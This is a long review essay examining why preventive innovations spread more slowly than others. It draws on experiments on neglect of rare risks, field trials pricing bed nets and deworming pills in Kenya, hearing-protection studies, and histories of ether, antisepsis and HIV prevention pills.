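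The people who sampled chose as if the less likely outcome were rarer than it was. They were more willing to risk a rare large loss and less interested in a rare large win. In the rows with an 80% chance, the less likely outcome is getting nothing, which has a 20% chance, and they seemed to neglect that too. Each percentage comes from only about 25 people, but the pattern appears in every row.

The result also poses a problem for a theory specific to prevention. If people neglect rare wins as much as rare losses, then a performance-improving innovation that usually does nothing and occasionally pays off hugely should also spread slowly. A precaution against a frequent harm, such as an umbrella in a wet country, should not face this obstacle. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the obstacle is the rarity of the payoff, which is narrower than Rogers's claim.

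Part of the explanation is that people stop looking too soon. They typically clicked about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button. With seven draws, 48% of people would never see a large loss that has a 10% chance of occurring on each draw, and would have no reason to think it exists. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that this sampling error explained the result, and that psychologists needed no new theory of how people weigh what they have seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that the effect goes beyond sampling error.

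This dispute matters for remedies. Good statistics should largely solve the problem if people neglect rare harms only because they have not experienced them, but may not be enough if people also discount harms they know about. Some evidence suggests that they do. When people who know the exact odds choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend at first to accept the certain loss. After fewer than five rounds of feedback, they come to prefer the gamble.

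Many researchers have repeated the basic experiment. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They confirmed the gap and attributed most of it to small samples, but some of it remained when there was almost no sampling error. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) calls the underweighting of rare events one of the most robust findings about decisions from experience.

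However, the gap is larger when one option is certain than when both are risky. In *The Reversed Description-Experience Gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016) attributed part of the usual gap to gambles that include a certain option. Once they accounted for which outcomes people had seen, they found the reverse of the usual pattern: people who learned from experience gave small probabilities more weight than those who read the odds.

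This is a serious limitation here because few precautions offer certainty. Someone who buys a lock still faces some risk of burglary, so the choice is between two gambles with different odds. The 28% figure probably exaggerates how readily experience would turn people against an imperfect precaution.

Just after a rare event, people making repeated choices act as if it has become less likely, according to *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*. This effect is strongest about three rounds after the event, perhaps because people feel that it is not due again so soon. Their sensitivity to the event then climbs to a peak 12 to 15 rounds after it, before fading again. Homeowners do not seem to react this way to floods. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that flood insurance purchases in American communities jump in the year after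 a flood and then gradually return to their earlier level. One reason may be that a flood is a much bigger shock than losing a few points on a screen, and neighbours and newspapers discuss it for months.

These experiments are also limited as evidence about diffusion because each participant decides alone. Nobody can copy a neighbour, so nothing corresponds to the coefficient of imitation in the Bass model. Random assignment gives good evidence that learning from experience causes people to choose differently, at least for small stakes, but the size of that effect cannot be used to estimate how many years a precaution's spread would be delayed.

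### Precautions that people have to repeat

If reading about a rare harm makes people cautious and experience then makes them careless, people might adopt a preventive innovation quickly and later stop using it. Yechiam, Erev and Barron (2006) found a similar pattern in *The Effect of Experience on Using a Safety Device*, which studied Israeli car owners whose radios had a detachable front panel. The radio is useless to a thief if the driver takes the panel away when parking. Nearly all buyers chose this type of radio although it cost more. Most detached the panel during the first two weeks, but they were much less likely to do so after a year.

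Sales figures alone would suggest that the detachable panel was a preventive innovation that spread quickly and almost completely, but they don't show whether owners prevented many thefts by removing it. Researchers who compare preventive innovations with others should therefore check whether adoption means buying the product or using it. A vaccine or an airbag requires only one decision, while seat belts, panels and condoms require a new decision each time, so a run of uneventful days can lead people to stop using them.

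The drop in use may have been reasonable. Owners may have learned that theft was rarer in their street than they had feared, or that carrying a panel around was more annoying than they had expected. If thieves had mostly stopped trying to steal this type of radio because other owners removed their panels, any one owner could also safely leave the panel in the car. A survey of drivers cannot show which of these happened. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the risk and so knows whether giving up a precaution is a good idea.

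In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (2020), participants repeatedly decided whether to install computer security updates whose cost sometimes varied. Varying the cost had a harmful effect, even though it made some updates free. Periods with free updates slowed people's learning of the best policy. Many participants also behaved as if they planned to wait until updating was cheap and then forgot, which is close to the procrastination that present bias predicts. The paper proposes making updates automatic instead of free, and asking users to choose a default policy before they have any experience.

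Choosing early may help because a warning seems to lose force once people have taken a risk without harm. In five experiments, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008, *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*) found that a warning had less effect when it came after a run of safe experience than when it came before. This is partly reasonable, because someone who has done something a hundred times without harm has learned that the harm is not very common. But a hundred safe trials provide very little evidence about a harm as rare as 1 in 10,000.

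Taxing the dangerous option is another possible remedy, but it can backfire. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) gave people one safe option and two risky ones, and taxed the more attractive risky one. In their first experiment, which was preregistered, a moderate tax made people safer but a heavy one made them less safe. The heavy tax probably drove people to the other risky option, which still looks good after a few tries. Penalizing one bad habit may therefore do harm if a worse one goes untaxed.

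### Insurance and the odds of a single trip

In the experiments above, people who read the odds tended to take rare losses seriously, but older research suggests the opposite. In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977) offered people insurance at a price equal to the average loss. A premium of 1 point might cover a 1-in-4 chance of losing 4 points, or a 1-in-100 chance of losing 100. A cautious person should most want to insure against the larger loss, because it could be ruinous. People more often insured against the smaller, likelier loss.

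Slovic and colleagues suggested that because people have limited time and cannot worry about everything, they ignore hazards whose probability falls below a threshold of concern. If so, making a rare disaster sound worse would do little, because people stop thinking about it before they consider how bad it would be. A promoter would do better to make the harm seem more probable.

The insurance result has not held up well. Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009) repeated the comparison in *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, using real money and controlling more carefully for other differences between the choices. Their participants bought more insurance against the rarer, larger losses. They concluded that when people outside the laboratory fail to insure against disasters, the cause is probably something other than the low probability itself. The later experiment deserves more weight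 because losing points in a game is a poor substitute for a loss that hurts. However, its participants were shown the odds and had to make a decision, so they could not ignore the hazard altogether, as a homeowner who never thinks about floods does.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, calculated that an American's chance of dying on one car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance of a disabling injury about 1 in 100,000. Over fifty years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, these risks add up to about a 1% chance of death and a one-in-three chance of at least one disabling injury.

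They then showed people the odds for either a single trip or a lifetime. Of those who saw the lifetime odds, 39% said they expected to use seat belts more, against about 10% of those who saw the single-trip odds. In the lifetime group, 78% supported a law requiring protection in cars, compared with 54% in the single-trip group. Nobody observed whether these people later wore seat belts. Intentions tend to change much more than behaviour, so the true effect on belt use was probably a good deal smaller.

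Lifetime figures could also be misleading if they included the total danger but not the total effort. At five seconds a trip, fastening a belt 40,000 times takes about 56 hours. If a belt halves the risk of death and the victim would otherwise have lived another thirty years, it saves about 1,300 hours of life on average, even ignoring injuries. Dividing both totals by 40,000 gives five seconds of effort for nearly two minutes of life on each trip, so belts are just as worthwhile when people consider one trip at a time. If the lifetime figures do change what people do, at least some of the people who refuse belts are making a mistake, unlike Herley's computer users.

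None of these experiments tested how firms decide, but a company may see the lifetime odds without anyone having to present them. A firm with 1,000 drivers, each making 800 trips a year, could expect about eight disabling injuries a year and a death about every four years. Its safety manager would have a record to learn from, and its insurer would ask about it. Experiments on individuals may therefore overstate how easily a large organisation would overlook such a hazard. But for a disaster that strikes one company in a thousand each year, the manager's own records would be almost as uninformative as one driver's memory of a safe trip.

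## Field experiments with preventive products

Since about 2000, economists have studied decisions about real precautions by offering preventive health products to households in low-income countries, often at randomly chosen prices. The stakes are much larger than in experiments played for points on a screen, and the researchers record what people buy rather than what they intend to buy.

Dupas and Miguel (2016) reviewed these experiments in *Impacts and Determinants of Health Levels in Low-Income Countries*. Poor households spend a lot treating acute illness but buy surprisingly little of many cheap products that help prevent it. This contrast alone is weak evidence that people undervalue prevention, because the products differ in price, quality and much else.

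The most direct comparison in the review is a 2009 experiment by Cohen, Dupas and Schaner. They offered malaria drugs at different prices in the same part of western Kenya where earlier researchers had sold mosquito nets. Demand for the drugs fell much less as the price rose than demand for the nets had, especially among the poor. Both products targeted the same disease in roughly the same population. But people buy a drug when they are already ill, so its benefit is quicker, more certain and easier to notice than a net's, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters. It also compares prevention with treatment, not with a performance-improving product.

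People may also credit treatment for recoveries it did not cause. In the same experiment, about half of the adults who tested negative for malaria bought a malaria drug anyway. Many illnesses pass on their own, so a person who takes the wrong drug often recovers and may well conclude that it worked. Someone who stays healthy while sleeping under a net has no recovery to credit to the net.

### Take-up at different prices

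One of the earliest price experiments, reported in Kremer and Miguel's *The Illusion of Sustainability*, took place in fifty Kenyan primary schools that had been giving pupils free pills against intestinal worms. In 2001, a randomly chosen half of the schools began charging an average of about 30 cents per child, a fifth of what the programme cost. In the free schools, 75% of pupils took the pills, compared with 18% in the schools that charged. Parents of sicker children were no more likely to pay than other parents.

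In 2007, Cohen and Dupas had twenty Kenyan prenatal clinics offer pregnant women bed nets worth $7 at one of four prices, from nothing to 60 cents. Dupas later gave households vouchers that they could use to get nets at a local shop within three months.

*Keeping the Doctor Away* (Meredith, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 999 Kenyan households received discount coupons for children's rubber shoes. Shoes help prevent hookworm, a parasite that usually enters through bare feet. The shoes sold for about $1.13 in shops, and the coupons were valid for about two months. The table also includes an experiment by Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro, who went door to door in Zambia selling a chlorine solution for purifying water.

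| Product | Price and share of people who took it |
|---|---|
| Deworming pills, Kenya | free: 75%; about $0.30: 18% |
| Bed nets at clinics, Kenya | free: 99%; $0.15: 92%; $0.30: 72%; $0.60: 39% |
| Bed nets by voucher, Kenya | $0.60: 73%; $1.50: 33%; $3.50: 6% |
| Children's shoes, Kenya | $0.07: 93%; $0.47: 77%; $0.73: 51%; $0.87: 42% |
| Chlorine solution, Zambia | $0.09: about 80%; $0.25: about 50% |

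Dupas and Miguel show that demand for preventive products usually stays high at a small price, although people often summarise this research as showing that demand collapses as soon as a product stops being free. They plotted fifteen combinations of product and country, thirteen of which included a price of about 50 cents. In nine of the thirteen, more than 65% of people bought at that price. Demand dropped sharply between zero and a small price in only two cases, the deworming pills and a chlorine solution in Kenya.

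Demand was low even at prices well below cost, but this may not be because the products were preventive. The Kenyan households in the shoe experiment lived on about $12 a week, and they might have been just as sensitive to the price of a torch or a cooking pot. None of the experimenters sold the same households a performance-improving product at the same range of prices.

Cohen and Dupas also found that women did not neglect nets they got for free. About 60% of the women who got a net were using it two months later, whatever the price. The researchers gave some women a surprise refund just after they had paid, to separate the effect of having paid from the effect of being willing to pay. Neither affected use. With free distribution, about 59% of all the women therefore used a net, compared with about 23% at 60 cents.

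Among the households with vouchers, use of the nets rose from 60% after three months to over 90% after a year. Among the Israeli car owners, use of the detachable radio panels declined over time. One possible reason for the difference is that a net also keeps off the bites and whine of mosquitoes, so the user benefits every night whether or not it prevents malaria.

Glasses, a performance-improving product, did worse in a study of nearly 20,000 primary school pupils in China. About 16% of the pupils needed glasses, but only 15% of those had them. When researchers handed out free glasses, only about a third of the pupils who needed them were wearing them at unannounced checks, even though glasses improve sight as soon as a child puts them on. Kenya and China differ too much for a fair comparison, but a quick and noticeable benefit was clearly not enough to make most pupils wear the glasses.

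### Why a small price puts people off

The deworming experiment seems at first to support the externality explanation. Worms spread through contaminated soil and water, and Miguel and Kremer had estimated that three-quarters of the social benefit of the pills comes from reduced transmission. A parent who pays for the pills therefore gets only a small part of the total benefit.

Parents also seemed to become less keen on the pills as they learned more. The programme had started earlier in some schools, chosen at random. Each additional friend or relative with children in an early school made a parent's own child about 3 percentage points less likely to take the pills. Parents with more of these contacts were also more likely to say the drugs did not work. Kremer and Miguel suggest that people learned how little of the benefit went to their own family, and were disappointed when children caught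 worms again.

But the parents may have been right that the pills did little. Taylor-Robinson and colleagues (2012) reviewed 42 trials and found insufficient evidence that deworming campaigns improve nutrition, haemoglobin or schooling, although studies in this part of Kenya had found important benefits. If the sceptics are right, the parents' refusals look reasonable, like those of Herley's computer users.

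Deworming pills are also an awkward example of prevention, because they treat an infection that the child already has. But they resemble preventive products in that most infections are light, often without symptoms, and health improves gradually. The low demand for this treatment suggests that uptake depends more on whether people feel better than on whether a product prevents or cures illness.

Lack of cash is another obstacle, though it was not among the five theoretical causes. In the shoe experiment, households also played games for small random sums of money. Winning the average amount, about 47 cents, raised the share who bought shoes by about 8 percentage points, roughly as much as cutting the price by 11 cents. In the Indian state of Orissa, 52% of households bought at least one full-price bed net when they could pay in instalments. When researchers later sold nets for cash, about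 11% bought any.

A shortage of cash also holds back purchases that aren't preventive. In Tangier, Morocco, 69% of households accepted a loan for a piped water connection, a convenience that people notice every day and that cost about $1,000 on average. Slow uptake of an expensive preventive product in a poor country may therefore have little to do with prevention.

Some products are also unpleasant. Only about 60% of households in the Kenyan chlorine study took the solution even when it was free, possibly because it can leave a taste in the water. Circumcision partly protects men against HIV, but when researchers offered 1,634 men in Malawi a subsidised operation, nobody accepted at full price and only 3.1% accepted when it was free.

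### Telling people about a hidden harm

If people reject a preventive product because they don't know about the harm, information should raise demand. Meredith and colleagues tested this by reading half of the Kenyan households a script about how children catch worms, how dangerous worms are and how shoes help. Those households scored 34 percentage points higher on a quiz than the others, who averaged 29%, and were still 24 points ahead about three months later. But they bought no more shoes than the others, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large effect.

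The same researchers had run smaller experiments with soap and vitamins in Guatemala (350 participants), India (455) and Uganda (516). In Guatemala the health lessons lasted an hour and a half each morning for five days. Information clearly raised purchases for only one of the six combinations of product and country, soap in India. Even if information had no effect anywhere, at least one of six independent tests would reach the usual 5% significance level about a quarter of the time.

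Dupas told some Kenyan households about the illness and death that a bed net could prevent, and others about the money it could save them. Neither message raised purchases. This is evidence against Rogers's advice to stress relative advantage, at least when promoters do so in a single short visit. Longer hygiene campaigns in other countries have changed behaviour, though some also supplied soap.

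General lessons leave people to guess whether the danger applies to them. Results were better when researchers in Bangladesh, where many wells contain arsenic, tested wells and told households whether their own water was safe. Of those who learned that their well was unsafe, 60% switched to another, compared with 8% of households in control areas over the same period. Switching required some walking but no money. Personal information does not always work, though. When researchers sent parents report cards on their children's weight, they learned from the cards but did not meaningfully change what they did.

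An older factory experiment tested more directly whether people take precautions once they can see a hidden harm. Noise damages hearing over years, too gradually for workers to notice. But a noisy shift also causes a temporary hearing loss, which a test can detect and which can serve as a proxy for the permanent damage. Zohar, Cohen and Azar (1980) ran the experiment in two departments of a metal fabrication plant, each with about 80 workers. Workers in both departments heard a standard lecture on protecting their hearing. Those in one department also took tests that showed how much hearing they lost during a shift with earplugs and without them.

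Observers recorded earplug use for a month before the tests and five months after. In the tested department, use rose from 30–50% to 85–90%. In the other department, it seldom exceeded 10%. Workers who joined the tested department later also wore earplugs without having taken the tests, so the practice seems to have become a norm. Posters, lectures and disciplinary action had all failed at this plant before.

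This result strongly supports the idea that invisibility is an obstacle, but the experiment has several problems. Two departments are a very small sample, and they may have differed from the start. The plant posted test results in the production halls, and managers strongly supported the effort, so social pressure probably contributed. Being tested may also matter more than seeing the result. In a study of eight noisy plants, Karmy and Martin (1980) found that hearing tests raised the use of ear protection even though nobody told the workers their results.

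Lusk (1999) evaluated a programme that significantly increased the use of hearing protection but had no effect on people's stated intention to use it in future, so measuring intentions alone would not have revealed the improvement.

### Rewards and visible signals

In villages around Udaipur, in the Indian state of Rajasthan, vaccination was free but hard to get, because about 45% of health workers were absent on any given day. Banerjee and colleagues (2010) set up reliable, well-advertised vaccination camps in some randomly chosen villages. In others they added a small reward to the camps: a kilogram of lentils for each visit and a set of plates when the child had received the full course. The share of children fully vaccinated was 6% in villages without camps, almost 18% with camps alone and 39% with camps and rewards.

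The effect of the camps suggests that inconvenience was part of the problem. The effect of the lentils is harder to interpret. Banerjee and colleagues thought the lentils might overcome present bias by turning a small immediate loss into a small immediate gain. But Dupas and Miguel note that about three-quarters of parents came for the first two injections without a reward, and that the lentils mainly stopped families dropping out after the third. Perhaps parents did not realise that the later doses mattered, and took the reward as a sign that they did.

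Experiments with bed nets provide some further evidence against present bias. A procrastinator with a voucher for a free net should put off the trip to the shop until the voucher is about to expire. Most Kenyan households with such vouchers redeemed them almost immediately, and researchers in several similar experiments saw no rush near the deadline either. But some people will pay to restrict their own future choices, which makes little sense unless they expect to give in to temptation. In the Philippines, 11% of smokers accepted an offer to deposit money that they would lose if they were still smoking six months later. About two-thirds of those who accepted failed to quit and lost their deposits.

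Experiments with HIV prevention allow a rough comparison of immediate and delayed rewards. In Malawi, Thornton offered people money to collect the result of an HIV test, and the share who did so rose from 35 to 78%. In a later Malawian study, Kohler and Thornton promised people up to about $16 if they were still HIV-negative after a year. This affected neither their reported sexual behaviour nor their HIV status. Present bias would explain both results, but the tasks also differed in difficulty, since collecting a test result takes one trip and avoiding HIV may take a year of restraint. A reward earned over months did work in Tanzania, where offering $20 at each four-monthly test reduced curable sexually transmitted infections, although offering $10 did not.

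Rogers warned that people who adopt something for a reward may not keep using it, but this did not hold in an experiment by Zohar and Fussfeld (1981). Supervisors in a very loud textile mill rewarded weavers for wearing earplugs with tokens they could exchange for gifts. Use rose from 35 to 90% within about a week and stayed there for five months after the tokens ended. The reward may have lasted just long enough to establish a habit, or a norm like the one in the metal plant. The tokens worked about as well as the hearing tests had, so one cannot infer from a remedy's success that it removed the original obstacle.

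A visible signal can act as a reward too. Karing (2024) ran a 26-month experiment with 120 public clinics in Sierra Leone, where some children received bracelets whose colour showed which vaccinations they had completed on time. Other clinics gave out a plain bracelet, to separate the effect of the signal from that of the gift. A colour that marked the fourth of five visits had no clear effect, but one that marked the fifth, which included the measles vaccine and which parents valued more, substantially increased the share of children who completed the course.

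The bracelets let neighbours see that a parent had taken the precaution, though the averted disease remained invisible. This supports the idea that making use visible can speed adoption even when nobody can see the result, but only if people admire what the signal shows.

### From take-up to spread

Most of these experiments measured the share of people who took a product within a few weeks or months. This does not show how steeply adoption would rise over decades, or where it would level off. The researchers also removed the kind of delay Griliches found in the American South, because they brought the product, or a coupon for it, to people who might otherwise have waited years for a shop to stock it.

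A few experiments also examined how adopters influence their neighbours. In the first year of Dupas's experiment, households that had to pay for a bed net were more likely to buy one if many of their neighbours had received cheap nets. A year after the first vouchers, Dupas offered every household another net at $2.30. Households that had received a large subsidy the first time were more willing to buy, so experience with a net seems to have increased demand.

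In the second year, the effect of neighbours reversed. Households whose neighbours had cheap nets were less likely to buy one, probably because widespread nets had already reduced the risk of malaria. Successful prevention can therefore discourage further adoption. A contagious disease might keep circulating at a low level because each remaining household gains too little from protecting itself.

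From the start, parents' experience with deworming made other parents less likely to use the pills. In the Bass model, the coefficient of imitation was negative, so seeding the pills in a few schools would have slowed their spread to others. Good experiences with a product can increase demand among friends, but disappointing ones can reduce it, and preventive products may disappoint people even when they work.

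For shoes, Meredith and colleagues found no clear effect of neighbours either way. This is surprising because shoes are visible, and most parents said that seeing other children wearing shoes made them want a pair. One reason may be that neighbours also knew about the coupons. About 78% of parents thought they would look like bad parents if they refused shoes at a low price, but only 50% thought so at a high price, so a household whose coupon gave a small discount had an excuse not to buy. The estimates for geographical neighbours were also too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect.

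These findings apply most directly to poor families buying cheap products for themselves. Lack of cash and ignorance of the risk should matter less for a company, which can borrow money and hire someone to read the evidence. Externalities could matter just as much, since a company that pays for a precaution may also get little of the benefit.

### Whether the harm falls

Wider use of a precaution does not guarantee less harm. The shoe experiment measured purchases rather than worm infections, and its researchers knew of no randomised trial at the time that tested whether wearing shoes reduces infection. The factory studies measured earplug use rather than hearing loss. Three decades after the metal plant experiment, Rabinowitz (2010) wrote that evidence that such programmes prevent hearing loss was still lacking.

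The BetterBirth trial in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh tested a World Health Organization checklist of simple practices for safe childbirth, such as washing hands and giving a drug to prevent heavy bleeding. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who had written an essay on why some medical ideas spread slowly, helped lead it. Coaches visited birth attendants at 60 health facilities over eight months to help them use the checklist, while 60 similar facilities carried on as usual. The trial covered more than 157,000 births and measured both use of the practices and harm to mothers and babies.

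Semrau and colleagues reported in 2017 that coaching spread the practices well. Two months after it began, attendants at a sample of the coached facilities carried out 73% of the 18 practices that observers checked, compared with 42% at the others. At one year, after the coaching had ended, the gap had narrowed to 62% against 44%. But the main measure of harm, which combined deaths of mothers and babies with serious complications for mothers in the first week, was nearly the same in both groups, at 15.1% with coaching and 15.3% without.

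A count of completed practices would have made the programme look like a success. The practices may have been the wrong ones to concentrate on, or attendants may not have done them consistently enough. Some dangerous births also need skills, supplies or surgery that a small clinic does not have, even if its staff follow a checklist carefully. The programme may still have had some benefit, since the margin of error included a reduction in harm of up to 17%. But the researchers could not tell whether coaching had prevented any harm, even though they studied more than 157,000 births and the harm was far more common than in the 1-in-1,000 example.

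## Case histories that pair a preventive innovation with another

Case histories can follow an innovation for decades, longer than field experiments do. A single slow case is weak evidence about prevention, so it helps to pair it with another involving the same adopters or the same product. If the same surgeons took up one innovation quickly and another slowly, a general dislike of novelty cannot explain the difference. If people readily take a pill as a treatment but not as a precaution, the trouble of swallowing it is unlikely to be the reason. The paired cases usually differ in many other ways, though, and any of these could also explain the difference in adoption.

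### Ether and antisepsis

The best-known pair comes from nineteenth-century surgery. In *Slow Ideas*, Gawande (2013) compared ether, which stopped the pain of operations, with antisepsis, which prevented wound infections. On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a surgical patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The surgeon Henry Jacob Bigelow published a report on 18 November. Surgeons in Paris and London were using ether by mid-December, and surgeons in most regions of the world by the following June. Within seven years, almost every hospital in America and Britain had adopted anaesthesia.

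Infection killed up to half of the patients who had major operations. Louis Pasteur's work persuaded the surgeon Joseph Lister that germs were responsible, and he began using carbolic acid to kill them on hands, instruments and wounds. He published his results in *The Lancet* in 1867, but his recommendations took a generation to become routine. Two decades after publication, surgeons at Massachusetts General soaked their instruments in carbolic acid but still operated in coats stiff with old blood and reused sponges without sterilising them.

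Gawande gives two reasons for the difference. Pain was immediate and visible, while germs were invisible and did their damage well after the operation. Ether also made the surgeon's work calmer, whereas antisepsis meant working in a mist of carbolic acid that burned the hands. Comparing the two innovations cannot show which reason mattered more, because ether had both advantages. If surgeons' discomfort was decisive, the case has little to do with prevention.

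Gawande also rejects three other explanations, perhaps too quickly:

- **Money.** He argues that a lower death rate would have attracted paying patients just as painless surgery did. But patients know whether an operation hurt, and they can hardly tell whether carbolic acid saved them from an infection. Stephanie Snow (2006), in *Operations Without Pain*, shows that private patients in London could get chloroform, the anaesthetic that largely replaced ether in Britain after 1847, even when their regular doctors disapproved. Patients had no similar way to press for antisepsis.
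- **Strange ideas.** Gawande notes that inhaling a gas to escape pain seemed as odd as germ theory. But a surgeon could see ether work without any theory, while Lister's rules seemed pointless to someone who did not believe in germs.
- **Difficulty.** Ether required an inhaler and a careful dose, so Gawande thinks it was no easier to use than antisepsis. Chloroform was much easier, since most people could learn to give it on a cloth. Lister's method had many steps, and he kept changing them.

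The difficulty also made antisepsis hard to judge from a trial. When a surgeon in Leeds reported that his colleagues had tried the method and given it up, one of them replied that any failures came from not following the rules properly. Although Worboys (2013) argues in *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery* that Lister's instructions were detailed and his changes were real improvements, a surgeon with poor results could not easily tell whether the method or his use of it was at fault.

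### How complete early anaesthesia was

Gawande measures the spread of anaesthesia and antisepsis differently. The seven years he gives for anaesthesia is the time until nearly every hospital had used it at all, while the generation he gives for antisepsis is the time until surgeons followed it routinely. Anaesthesia was also slow to become routine.

According to Stephanie Snow, many British doctors abandoned ether after their first experiments because it was hard to give and often made patients excited instead of unconscious. Surgeons at the London Hospital used chloroform in only 28% of 124 amputations between 1852 and 1857. Many feared it would further weaken a patient already in shock, and some thought pain was a useful stimulant. In army hospitals during the Crimean War, the share was between 60 and 95%, although the army's principal medical officer there had warned against chloroform.

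American surgeons were also selective, choosing whom to anaesthetise partly by sex, class and race because they believed that women, richer people and white people felt more pain (Coulehan, 1998, summarising Martin Pernick's book *A Calculus of Suffering*).

Zuck (2007), an anaesthetist who reviewed Stephanie Snow's book, thinks she exaggerates the early doubts. He objects that her samples are small, her tables are inconsistent in places, and she relies heavily on the casebooks of John Snow, who was the leading anaesthetist of the day and far from typical. Most of these objections concern her figures for John Snow and for King's College Hospital. The 28% figure comes from another hospital, though a single hospital may not have been typical either.

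John Snow's casebooks show that in 1854, after a run of deaths under chloroform, the number of hospital patients he anaesthetised fell by 17%, while the number of private patients fell by only 6%. Stephanie Snow attributes the fall in hospitals to surgeons' fear of further deaths, but Zuck points out that staff shortages or ward closures could also have reduced operations. If Stephanie Snow is right, surgeons were willing to take a precaution against a rare harm when the death happened in front of them and they might be blamed, whereas deaths from infection came days later and were expected.

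### How quickly antisepsis spread

Antisepsis spread at very different speeds across countries. Cross's *Early Medical Teaching in Bristol* describes Germany in 1875 as enthusiastic and France as lukewarm, and says few surgeons in England followed the method thoroughly. In *Abstracts and Gleanings*, a visitor to Paris that year reported that staff at two of the city's main hospitals had not heard of Lister's treatment. In *Lord Lister* (1918), a former student in London recalled that no surgical lecture at his large hospital mentioned antisepsis during his seven years there in the 1870s. Yet when Lister attended a congress in Amsterdam in 1879, the whole audience stood and cheered.

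The benefit was equally invisible in Munich and in London, so invisibility cannot explain these differences. Tröhler (2014), in *Statistics and the British controversy about the effects of Joseph Lister's system*, suggests that German and Swiss surgeons accepted ideas from the laboratory more easily than their British colleagues did. Surgeons in France and Italy had used carbolic acid on wounds before Lister published, though this evidently did little to help his method gain acceptance in Paris.

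Volkmann, in *General Acceptance of Antiseptic Methods* (1882), declared that no serious opposition remained and that no surgeon would dare to renounce antiseptic methods entirely. He was a leading German supporter of Lister, so he may have exaggerated. But a canvass of surgeons in Chicago, Philadelphia and New York, which Andrews reported in *The Present State of Opinion on Antiseptic Surgery in the United States* (1882), gives a fairly similar picture. Nearly all New York surgeons used antiseptic dressings, though very few followed Lister in full. Surgeons in Philadelphia were less keen, and one of the senior surgeons there had ridiculed the system.

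On this evidence, much of the profession had accepted some form of antisepsis about fifteen years after Lister's first papers. That is not unusually slow, even compared with the performance-improving techniques that Mansfield studied in large industrial firms. Antisepsis looks so slow beside ether mainly because ether spread exceptionally fast in its first few months.

Andrews also helps separate Gawande's two explanations. Surgeons who accepted antiseptics mostly dropped the spray, the most unpleasant part. The spray's benefit was no harder to see than the benefit of washing a wound, so discomfort and inconvenience probably explain the difference. But many surgeons also doubted, correctly, that the spray added anything, and Lister himself had given it up by 1890.

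### How good Lister's evidence was

If Lister's evidence was poor, some of the delay in adopting antisepsis was reasonable caution. He published statistics in 1870, almost three years after his first case reports. Of 35 patients who had amputations before he introduced antisepsis, 16 died, compared with 6 of 40 afterwards.

So large a fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The formula that gave 47,000 adopter-years for a harm of 1 in 1,000 gives only about 33 patients in each group for detecting a fall in deaths from 45% to 15%. Infection after surgery was therefore common enough for surgeons to learn about it from experience, unlike rare harms. Nobody could tell which patients carbolic acid had saved, but a busy surgeon who kept good records could see the difference in deaths within a few years.

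The weakness was in the comparison. Tröhler sets Lister's figures for amputations of the arm beside those that the historian David Hamilton calculated for the whole of the Glasgow Royal Infirmary, where Lister worked:

| Year | Death rate, whole infirmary | Deaths in Lister's wards |
|---|---|---|
| 1864 | 25% | 4 of 7 |
| 1865 | 9% | no figures |
| 1866 | 35% | 3 of 5 |
| 1867 | 60% | 0 of 3 |
| 1868 | 59% | 0 of 3 |
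| 1869 | 34% | 1 of 6 |

Lister said the hospital's records for 1865 were imperfect. Tröhler suspects he left out a good year because it would have made antisepsis look less impressive. Death rates at the infirmary had also swung widely for decades, from below 30% around 1845 to peaks of 65 to 75% in the 1850s, so a surgeon who began a new treatment after a bad year could expect some improvement even if the treatment had no effect. But Lister's death rate fell while the rate in the rest of the building rose, which is hard to explain by a general decline in infection.

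Critics also had a rival method. The surgeon Lawson Tait, who relied on strict cleanliness instead of Lister's techniques, reported only three deaths in a hundred operations to remove ovarian tumours. *The Lancet* repeatedly proposed setting aside a ward in a teaching hospital to compare the methods, but nobody did so. So a surgeon in 1875 could believe that infection was preventable and still doubt that Lister had found the best way to prevent it. Worboys argues that Lister's critics had very good reasons, given what surgeons knew at the time.

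Antisepsis, the preventive innovation, could not spread until ether, the performance-improving one, had. Before anaesthesia, surgeons worked as fast as they could, and the physician Clifford Allbutt, whom Zuck quotes, thought that no one racing through an amputation had time for antiseptic precautions.

### The same pill as treatment and as prevention

A pill that combines emtricitabine and tenofovir is used both to treat HIV and to prevent it, which allows a comparison of the two uses with the same product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2004 for treating HIV, together with other drugs. People without HIV can take it to avoid infection, a use called pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP. *Barriers and Facilitators of Oral PrEP Uptake Against HIV* (2026) reports that the FDA approved this use in July 2012, after the iPrEx trial showed in 2010 that it worked.

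The eight years between the approvals illustrate how much harder it is to test prevention than treatment, not a reluctance to adopt PrEP, since nobody had yet proved that it worked in people. A treatment trial can measure the amount of virus in every patient's blood within weeks. The iPrEx researchers had to enrol 2,499 people and wait for infections, of which there were 64 in the placebo group and 36 in the group that received the pill.

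Many more people now take HIV drugs as treatment than to prevent infection. At the end of 2024, about 31.6 million of the more than 40 million people living with HIV were taking them as treatment (Fauci and Folkers, 2025, *Treatment and prevention of HIV/AIDS*). *Seizing the moment* (2025) reports that 3.5 million people took HIV drugs preventively, as PrEP, in 2023, which was 16% of the global target of 21.2 million for 2025.

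HIV treatment had a long head start over PrEP, the use of HIV drugs to prevent infection. Effective drug combinations for treatment came into use in 1996. Eleven years later, at the end of 2007, nearly 3 million people in low- and middle-income countries were taking them, as were several hundred thousand in rich countries. PrEP reached 3.5 million users eleven years after its approval, so it had spread to about as many people as treatment had in the same length of time.

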